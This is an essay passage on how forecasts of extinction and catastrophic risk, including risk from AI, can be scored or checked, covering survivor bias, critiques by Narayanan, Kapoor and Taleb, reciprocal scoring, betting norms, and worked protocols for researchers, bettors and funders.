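Asking more questions would not help validate extinction forecasts, because they can be scored only if humanity survives. Suppose humanity faces ten dangers in succession, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone. One forecaster correctly gives each a 10% chance, and another gives each 0.1%. Humanity has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of surviving all ten. If it does, the first forecaster's average Brier score is 0.01 and the second's is 0.000001, where 0 is perfect, so the accurate forecaster looks too pessimistic.

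This is survivor bias, the error of judging only from cases that lasted long enough for someone to count them. Under the ordinary rules of evidence, surviving all ten dangers still favours the 0.1% forecaster by nearly 3 to 1 (0.99 / 0.35). In an ordinary test, a later disaster could move the evidence towards the higher estimate, but here the evidence can only move towards the lower one, even if the higher one is correct.

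A nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could score the forecasts, but they would have only one history to score them against. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since Nagasaki. If the chance of use had been 1% every year, the probability of going this long without it would have been 44%. At 0.1% a year, it would have been 92%. The record therefore favours the lower rate by only about 2 to 1. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that it might take centuries to find out who was well calibrated about such events, and that the answer would still come from "a quirky single run of history".

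### Too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use several of these problems to argue that governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic:

- Induction from similar past events. Insurers can predict car accidents because they have records of many similar drivers, but human extinction caused by AI has no close precedent.
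- Deduction from a reliable theory. Astronomers have counted thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand how size relates to frequency, so they can estimate the chance of an impact far larger than any on record. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI.
- Personal judgement, backed by a track record. Here, the forecaster doesn't need to explain the number, only to show that she has usually been right.

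They argue that a good track record isn't enough to make a forecast credible. If someone with a superb record of predicting elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it. They also point to the wide spread of answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, where the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

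In one thought experiment, they compare two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first always states it, while the second never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. They calculate that a scorer would need about a hundred million questions with the log score, or about a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% confident of seeing the first forecaster outscore the second. They conclude that exaggerating very small risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

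Those numbers are so large partly because the two imaginary forecasters answer different sets of questions, so luck on the ordinary questions obscures the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a chance below 1%. Roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule, and only about 1,000 of those would concern such rare events. A scorer who asked only about rare events could manage with even fewer. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the evidence favours a rival who said one in a million by 20 to 1. Exaggeration can therefore be detected in principle, but doing so takes hundreds of suitable questions, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that existing track records can't reveal it.

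They also think that forecasters have reasons to give high estimates. People who worry about AI may be more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting, and the log score penalizes anyone who gives too low a probability to an event that then happens. They argue that a forecaster who is unsure will therefore report the upper end of her range. This second reason is weak. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the risk is one in ten or one in 10,000. Under both scoring rules, she gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 5%. That is half the top of her range and 500 times the bottom, but it is her actual probability, so reporting it does not inflate the risk.

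Narayanan and Kapoor ultimately treat the question as one of political legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a good forecaster's opinion does not meet that standard. They do not object to forecasting AI's performance on tests or its effects on jobs, where a forecaster can build up a relevant record. If they had to trust someone's estimate of extinction risk, they would choose the superforecasters over the AI experts, because generalists trained in forecasting have often beaten specialists. But the Forecasting Research Institute has since found the two groups equally accurate on the tournament's near-term questions, so that pattern is no longer a good reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%.

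*P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a Doom Debates podcast episode and one of several replies to the essay, accused the essay's authors of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and can apply to an event that has never happened. This charge is mostly mistaken, because they say they have no objection in principle to giving probabilities to unique events. They object that these particular probabilities have too little support.

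Other defenders of forecasting repeat Karger's point that policymakers already rely on unstated forecasts, such as calling a risk "negligible". They also see the spread of estimates, and changes over time, as useful information. In December 2021, for example, the Metaculus community gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance. By 11 February 2022 it gave 70%, while some commentators still insisted that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence that forecasters can say something useful about unusual events, but the Ukraine question did not test estimates of tiny probabilities, and its outcome was known within months.

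Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. The best reply came from a reader, who argued that they cannot be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, and that policies should also have to work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof. That is a defensible political view, but it doesn't make low estimates of the risk more reliable than high ones.

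### Forecasts that leave out the size of the loss

The former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb has a different objection, which would apply even to a forecaster whose probabilities were perfect. In Taleb (2019), *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, a trader tells his boss that the market will probably rise, and the boss is furious to find that he has bet on a fall. If the market has a 90% chance of rising by 1% and a 10% chance of dropping by 20%, it falls by 1.1% on average, so the forecast and the bet are both right. A scorer who checked only whether the market rose would reward the forecast without measuring how large the losses could be.

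The difference matters most for what statisticians call fat-tailed quantities, in which a few extreme cases account for much of the total. Deaths in wars and epidemics are examples. For many such quantities, the chance of a loss X above a high threshold K is approximately

P(X > K) = L × K^(−α)

where L is a constant and a lower α means a fatter tail. Once the loss has passed the threshold, its average size is K × α / (α − 1). With α = 3, disasters that kill over a million people kill 1.5 million on average. With α = 1.15, a value that Taleb uses in one illustration, they kill 7.7 million. Two forecasters could agree exactly on the chance of passing a million and have completely different expectations of how many people will die. He argues that there is therefore no "typical" disaster for a yes-or-no forecast to be about.

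Question writers can partly answer him by asking about several thresholds, as the 2022 tournament did. The table uses the median forecasts that Williams reports for engineered pathogens by 2100. The last column counts each disaster at the lowest death toll in its range, so a disaster that kills between 1% and 10% of humanity counts as killing 1%.

| | Over 1% of humanity dies | At least 10% dies | Extinction | Lowest average loss |
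|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 0.8% | 0.01% | 0.12% of humanity |
| Biorisk experts | 10.25% | 3% | 1% | 1.27% of humanity |

On the question about 1% of humanity dying, the experts' probability is 2.6 times the superforecasters'. The experts' expected number of deaths is more than ten times as large, and most of it comes from extinction, an outcome on which nobody can score them. The number of experts is small, but the figures show how someone could score well on the threshold that is easiest to check and still be badly wrong about the expected number of deaths.

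Tetlock and colleagues reply that their tournaments were never meant to measure extreme losses, and that a government can't prepare fully for every disaster someone can imagine. If a frightening enough story were sufficient reason to act, objectors could veto everything from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Deciding which disasters to prepare for requires judging how probable they are, even if nobody writes the probabilities down. Tetlock and colleagues also ask what a US president would have done differently in the autumn of 2019 after raising their estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

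Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, argue that expert judgement fails to reflect extreme risks, and that forecasting tournaments are incompatible with the statistical methods designed for such risks. They seem right that a tournament score doesn't measure how well someone judges extreme losses. But those statistical methods extrapolate from smaller events of the same kind, so they work for floods and perhaps for epidemics, but help little with a danger that has no smaller versions to measure. Everyone has to rely on judgement for such dangers, and the useful question is whether any skill at judging frequent questions carries over to them.

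### Evidence that some skill carries over

The most encouraging results come from pooling many low forecasts. Friedman and colleagues rounded the Good Judgment Project's numbers into coarser categories, like the verbal probability scales that intelligence agencies use. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, which it would not have done if forecasters had been guessing within each category. The result did not depend on extreme probabilities. In an account published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which has an interest in warnings of mass atrocities, Friedman says that forecasters generally gained most from precision when describing very small probabilities, for example when distinguishing a 5% chance from a 2% chance.

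This is evidence that people can make fine distinctions near the bottom of the scale. But telling 5% from 2% is much easier than telling 1% from 0.1%, and all the results come from the same 288 questions. Someone could extend the test by asking forecasters how likely each of several hundred unrelated rare events is to happen within a year, such as dam failures, coups in stable democracies and large volcanic eruptions. A forecaster who did well would have shown that she can estimate small probabilities, but she would still need to know enough about pathogens or AI to apply that ability to them.

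Coherence checks look for sets of probabilities that cannot all be right, so they need no outcomes. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. He also gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid, and says that such an attack would raise his extinction estimate to one in a thousand. Those last two figures imply an extinction risk of at least 1% × 0.1%, or one in 100,000, which is ten times his overall estimate.

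Taleb mentions the classic reason to care about such contradictions, from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Someone with inconsistent probabilities will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 6% chance of happening by 2050 but only a 5% chance by 2100. She would pay 6 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it happens by 2050, and sell for 5 cents a ticket worth $1 if it happens by 2100. Whenever she collects $1 on the first ticket, she owes $1 on the second, so she loses at least a cent in every case.

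Coherence checks can show that at least one of a forecaster's estimates is wrong, but passing them doesn't show that any estimate is right. If the estimates are coherent and all very small, for example, multiplying every one by ten usually leaves them coherent.

Research on how to ask for small probabilities has found more problems than solutions. In the survey whose median answer for human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, the "1 in X" version also showed people reference odds, including 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. These probably pulled the answers down, just as a percentage scale pulls answers towards whole numbers between 1 and 99. Superforecasters and experts who have thought about the subject for years may be less easily swayed than the public. Researchers could test this by asking the same people for a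 percentage, odds, and a comparison with a familiar risk.

### Scoring forecasters on each other's judgement

If nobody can score a forecast against the outcome, organisers can score it against other forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing people with strong records into two groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median answer. Forecasters don't know what the other group will say, but they expect its members to try to be accurate. The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a "Schelling point", the answer people settle on when they need to agree without communicating.

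A prize for agreement does not by itself favour careful forecasts. Suppose three forecasters must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling, and any of these answers would win. Karger and colleagues show that the careful answer becomes the only stable one if everybody knows that at least one participant will always do the work, and if everyone who does the work expects the others to reach the same answer.

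They tested the idea on 1,284 members of the public, who answered ten questions about the state of the world on 30 June 2021, including oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They told one group that its forecasts would be scored against the facts, a second that its forecasts would be scored against those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that its forecasts would not be scored. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast, the group scored against the facts did slightly better than the group scored against the panel.

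The test differs in an important way from the intended use because, as *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out, the superforecasters were themselves scored against the facts, although the people predicting their answers did not know how. Scoring gives a panel a reason to be right, which makes its answers an excellent stand-in for the truth. On questions about extinction, each group predicts the answers of another group that is also only predicting people's answers, and none of these predictions are ever checked against the facts.

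The RAND Forecasting Initiative used this approach for its paired questions on the origin of COVID-19. The unscored question asked whether the virus came from a Wuhan laboratory, and the crowd's final forecast was 35.23%. The scored question asked forecasters to predict that figure. Someone who knew for certain whether the virus had leaked would therefore still have scored best by answering 35%, whichever was true. The organisers acknowledged that they were really asking what news would come out by October 2021 and how the crowd would react to it.

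Reciprocal scoring therefore rewards groups for agreeing even when they share the same mistake. Suppose the true risk of a catastrophe is 0.1%, but everyone has read the same alarming report and believes it is 1%. Both groups say 1% and get the best possible scores. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem in their mathematical model by assuming that individual errors average out to zero. They argue that in practice people with good records should have little bias. For extinction, that argument assumes that a good record on ordinary questions carries over, which is what is in question.

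The answer also depends on which group forecasters are paid to predict. A forecaster paid to predict the AI experts in the 2022 tournament should have put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and one paid to predict the superforecasters should have said 0.38%. The two groups had four months to exchange arguments and were rewarded for persuading each other, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. Narayanan and Kapoor add that because the tournament's medians are now public, future participants can start from them and make small adjustments. Their answers would then converge even if no one had learned anything.

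The method is more useful for narrower questions. Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen excellent forecasters to predict each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. No one can observe what would have happened under a different policy, but the teams had plenty of data on the disease and could rank the policies for the government within weeks. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that even if better forecasts help only with planning one to five years ahead, the expected number of lives saved would be massive. Improving such planning is a more plausible goal than settling the probability of extinction by 2100.

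### Ruling forecasters out

A track record can give much stronger evidence that a forecaster is bad than that he is good. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to extinction and to each of 50 other independent events, and five of the 50 happen. If his probabilities were right, the chance of five or more would be about 1 in 7,000, so nobody should rely on his small probabilities, including the one for extinction. Now suppose none of the 50 happens. The chance of that is 61% if the true probabilities were 1% and 95% if they were 0.1%, so this record is likely whether his estimates are accurate or ten times too high.

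The same applies to warnings. If someone has repeatedly given a 90% chance to disasters that did not happen, his 90% forecasts are much too high, and a funder can discount the next one. A funder can also set aside people who contradict themselves, who never state a probability low enough to test, or who have done badly on near-term questions about the same subject. If an AI forecaster has been wrong about every milestone for five years, a funder has good reason to doubt her account of how AI works, which her estimate of extinction probably depends on.

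Several people with good records will usually remain, and their estimates may still differ by a factor of ten or more. The funder can't tell from their scores on ordinary questions who is right, so it has to compare their reasons. It can also check whether the decision depends on the answer. If a grant looks worthwhile at both 0.1% and 1%, the funder doesn't need to choose between those estimates.

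## How the norms change what people say, and a working protocol

The economist Alex Tabarrok argued in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (Marginal Revolution, 2012) that betting makes people more honest because empty claims cost them money. Suppose a pundit says that a bill has a 90% chance of passing but privately believes the chance is 30%. If she has to bet at the odds she states, she pays 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bill passes, and expects to lose 60 cents. A pundit who really believes 90% expects to break even. Tabarrok added in *Bets and Beliefs* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) that betting makes people think harder and speak more precisely.

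Caplan goes further in *The Silence of the Bets*, a post on his blog Bet On It, where he hopes that the custom of betting will spur "frivolous voices to silence themselves" so that serious thinkers can hear each other. In another post, *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option*, he writes that a long winning record is a strong sign of good judgement, and that people who refuse all bets know deep down that they don't know what they are talking about.

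Some pundits make predictions they do not believe. On Edge, Tetlock describes Dick Morris, a Fox News commentator who forecast a big surge for the presidential candidate Mitt Romney. Morris later admitted that he had known the campaign was falling apart and had wanted to encourage his own side. A bet might have made him reconsider, though a pundit whose audience rewards loyalty may be willing to lose a few hundred dollars.

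### Experiments with small payments

Several experiments have tested whether money changes what people say about politically charged facts. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues found in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2013) that small payments for correct answers, and for admitting "don't know", sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. In one of their experiments, each correct answer improved a respondent's chance of winning a gift card. Tabarrok cites that experiment to support his argument in *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

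In a more recent experiment, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026, *When Talk Isn't Cheap*) asked Americans to forecast inflation over the next year, once before the 2024 presidential election and again after the new president took office. Some participants would receive a fixed $4 a year later, while others would receive up to $10, depending on their accuracy. In the fixed-payment group, the Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.72% to 11.62% after the presidency changed hands, and the Republicans' fell from 6.02% to −2.12%. Paying for accuracy reduced the gap between the parties' forecasts by about 70%. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that even a few dollars can change the forecasts people give.

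Other experiments found smaller effects. Rholes and Wabitsch cite one in which payments reduced partisan differences by a third. In *Sincerely Misled*, a set of three experiments on true and false political messages, 66% to 78% of the differences remained, and some people gave up more than $7 rather than change their answers. They apparently believed much of what they said, and payments that discourage insincere answers can't correct sincere mistakes.

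The review *Expressive Survey Responding* calls the evidence for insincere answers "limited and ambiguous". It argues that partisans often treat factual claims as interchangeable justifications for loyalties they already have. If making one claim would lose them money, they can drop it and keep the loyalty. A researcher who loses a bet on one AI milestone could likewise find a different argument for the same warning. These experiments also paid people for private survey answers, whereas someone who publicly warns of catastrophe has an audience, and often funders, to please.

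### Why people accept or refuse bets

Critics of betting often point out that the stakes are tiny. A commenter on Econlib (2016) told Caplan that his bets were "a pittance" compared with his salary. Cowen thinks that people make small bets to express themselves, much as they cheer for a sports team, and that how they spend their money and time reveals more about their beliefs. He also finds Caplan inconsistent, because Caplan's own theory is that people become more rational when they have more to lose.

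Caplan replies in Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* that people put their money into separate mental accounts, so a bet on a question is the best evidence of what someone thinks about it. The inflation experiment supports him on small stakes. But its participants could gain only money, whereas public bettors also get attention, as Colbourn did when he bet partly to show how seriously he took AI risk.

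In *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013), the economist Noah Smith describes betting on both sides of the same question. He bet Brad DeLong, at 50 to 1, that US inflation would go over 5% by July 2015, and then bet Patrick Chovanec, at 25 to 1, that it would not. The stakes were pizza dinners. If inflation passed 5%, Smith would win 50 dinners and owe 25. Otherwise he would win one and lose one. He couldn't lose overall, so nobody could infer his forecast from the two bets together. Someone who saw only the bet with DeLong would have concluded that he gave high inflation at least a 2% chance. He says he made that bet largely to publicise how low inflation was and to have an excuse to go out for pizza.

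Tabarrok answers that such cases are unusual, because most bets between two people have no matching bet elsewhere. That is probably true of bets on catastrophes. Bettors can handle the exceptions by disclosing any other bets or investments that depend on the same event.

Whether a bet is worth taking also depends on wealth. Suppose a student with $2,000 and a professor with $100,000 each get the same benefit from every doubling of their money. To take a $1,000 bet at even odds, the professor needs only a 50.3% chance of winning, but the student needs 63%. If both think they have a 60% chance, the professor should accept and the student should refuse. People also refuse for practical reasons. One blogger on Econlib would need extremely favourable odds to be interested, and doubts that a stranger would pay up on a $100,000 bet.

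Refusing to bet is therefore weak evidence of ignorance. A refusal is stronger evidence when the stake is small and the claim is used to justify a policy. Another Econlib commenter argued that someone who won't risk a tiny share of their wealth on a claim should not ask the state to restrict other people's freedom because of it. That is a fair challenge both to people who want to restrict AI and to people who want to leave it unrestricted.

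Armantier and Treich (2013) show in *Eliciting beliefs* that larger payments can distort the probabilities risk-averse people report, even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and receives $100 minus $100 times the squared gap between her forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Saying 80% earns her $96 if it happens and $36 if it doesn't. Saying 60% earns her $84 or $64, which is $4 less on average but varies much less. If she is risk-averse, larger payments make her more tempted to say 60%.

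### Side effects

Self-scoring can lead people to choose easy questions. Prieto suspected that grant investigators avoided the hardest long-range ones, and tournament organisers face the same temptation. GiveWell runs a staff tournament with questions about elections, Olympic results and whether celebrity couples will stay together through the year. These questions are good practice because the answers come quickly, but a high score on them is weak evidence that someone can forecast the results of a water programme. The best remedy is to have someone else choose some of the questions and to report practice scores separately.

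Cowen worries that pressure to bet will become "a tax upon ideas". In Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, Caplan admits that the norm could tax thinking out loud, but concludes that it taxes only people who do so and then refuse to back down after constructive criticism. His answer doesn't cover serious worries with no obvious date, such as a gradual loss of human influence over institutions run by AI. It is hard to find documented cases of people suppressing such worries, since silence leaves little trace. The "don't know" answers in the survey experiment suggest that some silence is honest and useful. But researchers should be able to publish undated worries under a separate heading, without a number and without anyone treating them as failed forecasts.

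Even-odds bets, such as those on Long Bets, also discourage people from backing improbable ideas, which can be very valuable when everyone else dismisses them. A commenter on Overcoming Bias notes that prediction markets are better for such ideas because they pay more to people who are right when others are wrong. Two bettors can get the same benefit by agreeing on long odds.

Readers may also mistake a precise number for strong evidence. The nearest documented case is Open Philanthropy's small set of forecasts above 90%, of which only slightly more than half came true. Muehlhauser reports that untrained people are commonly overconfident, and that statements they make with 90% confidence might be true only 70% of the time. Training helps, but forecasters should also record how long they spent on each number and what they based it on. An 8% reached in three days from four comparable cases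 deserves more trust than an 8% reached in two minutes with no base rate.

Bets can also give forecasters a financial interest in the outcome. In 2012, Nate Silver, whose model favoured Barack Obama to win re-election, offered a critic a bet while blogging for the *New York Times*. The newspaper's public editor objected that this would help critics portray him as a partisan trying to sway the result. Tabarrok replied that Silver should be willing to take either side at his model's odds. He suggested that the newspaper bet part of Silver's salary on a randomly chosen side and not tell him which side until after the election.

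Assigning Silver's side of the bet at random and hiding it from him would remove his reason to root for one candidate, but also his financial reason to be accurate. Suppose he says a candidate has a 75% chance but believes it is 60%. If the newspaper buys a ticket on his behalf for 75 cents that pays $1 if the candidate wins, he expects to lose 15 cents. If it sells one, he expects to gain 15 cents. On average, the false number costs him nothing. Letting a well-informed opponent choose the side would restore the penalty. Paying him by a proper scoring rule would also work, provided the sums were small and he had no other money at stake in the election.

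Cowen's broader complaint, quoted on Overcoming Bias, is that betting locks people into positions and makes the result about who has higher status. The reply there is that people who don't bet also root for their own side, and betting at least rewards people for being right.

*Participating in a climate prediction market can increase concern about global warming* gives each side some support. Cerf, Matz and Maciver gave 70 people $20 each to bet on events such as monthly temperatures. Overall, their concern about climate change did not rise compared with a control group. It rose among those who did well and fell among those who did badly, and this pattern was equally strong among believers and sceptics. A sceptic who wins by predicting a cool month has no reason to become more worried, so some participants may have been reacting to winning or losing rather than to the evidence.

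The second study, a larger one with 664 people, did not find that attitudes depended on winnings. People who bet on the climate became slightly more concerned, and they answered about 1.6 more of 20 factual questions correctly than people who bet on sport and entertainment. Betting seems better at getting people to learn facts than at changing their attitudes.

### What the norms leave out

A forecaster can follow all these norms and still reason badly, since a good score may come from luck or from copying a market. Someone therefore has to read the argument as well as check the score. Entries in GiveWell's comment contest on Metaculus were judged on their clarity, reasoning and impact, and the winners pointed out kinds of information that GiveWell's researchers had not considered.

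Most bets also pay the same amount however large the loss is. In December 2009, the economist Bob Murphy bet David Henderson $500 that US consumer prices would rise by at least 10% within a 12-month period before January 2013. Murphy would have collected the same $500 whether prices rose by 10% or tripled.

Successful warnings can look like mistakes. Suppose a researcher gives a laboratory outbreak a 20% chance, a government responds with better safety rules, and the chance falls to 5%. If no outbreak happens, her original forecast has a squared error of 0.04, which is worse than the 0.0001 of a critic who said 1%. If she states in advance what chance she expects with and without new rules, the critic can't easily claim to have been the better forecaster, but this can't show that her warning prevented the outbreak.

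Some valuable work produces no dated forecasts. Greaves's analysis of what counts as an existential catastrophe makes no predictions, but it helps people write better forecasting questions. A funder who rewarded only scorable results would undervalue it.

### A page for a researcher

1. Write the warning as an event with a number, a calendar date, a data source and an adjudicator.
2. If the number depends on a condition, forecast the condition and both branches.
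3. Add three interim questions that someone can judge within three years. Let a person who disagrees choose at least one, and say how each answer would change the main number.
4. Beside each number, note the time spent and the main evidence.
5. List undated worries separately and leave them unscored.
6. Disclose any job, investment or bet that gives you an interest in the outcome.
7. Archive the page, review it on the same day each year, and add changes with reasons without deleting anything.
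8. Ask an outsider to score whatever has come due.

Choosing the number may take only minutes, as it did for most of Open Philanthropy's forecasts. The rest of the initial work takes six and a half hours: two hours for the criteria, an hour for each interim question, and 90 minutes for a colleague's comments and the archive. With two hours for each yearly review, the whole record would take about 25 hours over ten years.

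### A page for two bettors

Murphy's bet shows why bettors should agree beforehand on what the result will mean. Paul Krugman treated it as a contest between schools of economics, according to Henderson (Econlib, 2012). DeLong said Murphy needed to study at Krugman's feet, although Krugman had not been part of the bet. Caplan called the gloating deplorable in Econlib's *Hail Bob Murphy* (2012), because Murphy had at least risked his money and reputation. Murphy recalls in *Two Views (?) On Using Bets to Test Economic Theories* (2013) that another economist, Daniel Kuehn, then asked what betting was for, if not to test theories. Losing at even odds showed that Murphy had probably been too confident about high inflation. Whether the loss also counted against his theory depended on how firmly the theory implied high inflation by 2013, which the terms of the bet did not specify.

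1. Each bettor writes down a probability before discussing the odds.
2. Set the price halfway between the two. If one says 40% and the other 10%, a $1 ticket costs 25 cents, and each expects to gain 15 cents.
3. Agree on the criteria, the date and whether either side can claim an early win.
4. Name a judge and a substitute, get their consent, and say who wins if neither can decide.
5. State the stake in money and as a share of each person's yearly income. A stake of $500 is 0.25% of $200,000 but 1.7% of $30,000.
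6. Disclose other bets and investments that depend on the event, and any hope of publicity.
7. Choose how the loser will pay.
8. Each bettor writes two sentences on what they will conclude if they win and if they lose.

*Long Term Bets* (2019) compares three ways of paying a bet. If the bettors trust each other and the sum is small, an email is enough. For larger sums, they can put the money in a joint investment account, though one of them could still cheat or disappear. Long Bets is the safest, but its foundation takes half of the investment returns. On a 30-year bet, that would be about 41% of the final pot if investments grew by 4% a year on top of 2% inflation. As a cheaper alternative, the post suggests having a trusted friend invest the money and pay all of it to the winner's charity.

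If two bettors each spend three hours on the terms, and the judge spends one hour reading them and two deciding, the bet takes nine hours of work. At $50 an hour, that is $450, so most $100 bets don't justify the full procedure. A dispute over cause could take far longer to judge, as in the Rootclaim debate, where each judge needed about 100 hours.

### A page for a funder

1. Require at least five predictions for each grant, with dates and criteria.
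2. Make at least two of them about the risk or a step that should reduce it, and one about something that could go wrong.
3. Have a colleague choose at least one question.
4. Estimate the chance of the main result with and without the grant.
5. Score each prediction on its due date, even if the grant is still running. If the data are late, record that and set one new date.
6. Have an outsider audit a random sample of scored and unscored predictions every year.
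7. Publish calibration, discrimination, the number left unscored and the auditor's disagreements.
8. Do not base anyone's pay or promotion on their score.

Suppose a group wants companies that sell custom-made DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. An investigator gives companies with 80% of sales a 50% chance of doing so by the end of 2029 with the grant and 35% without it. She also thinks that such checks would lower the chance of an engineered pandemic over the following decade from 2% to 1.8%. The expected effect of the grant is

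(0.50 − 0.35) × (2% − 1.8%) = 0.03 percentage points

or about 1 in 3,300. Only the 50% can be scored if the funder makes the grant, but writing down the other numbers lets colleagues challenge them.

The table estimates the yearly cost for a funder that makes 100 grants.

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Routine predictions | 300, at 2 minutes each | 10 |
| Predictions about risk | 200, at 20 minutes each | 67 |
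| A colleague's questions | 100 grants, at 45 minutes each | 75 |
| Scoring | 500, at 5 minutes each | 42 |
| Outside audit | 150 predictions, at 90 minutes each | 225 |
| **Total** | | **419** |

That is about four hours per grant, or a little under a quarter of one full-time job. If investigators spent two minutes on each of the 500 predictions, which is consistent with Prieto's "seconds or minutes", the forecasting itself would take 17 hours. Training would add a few hours per person in the first year. This is probably worth the time, since Muehlhauser cites a study in which one hour of training in probability noticeably improved accuracy.

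The audit accounts for more than half the total. A small funder could run it every three years, or check 50 predictions instead of 150, though the error rate would then be less certain. Cutting the audit altogether would be a mistake, because investigators would again be the only judges of their own predictions.
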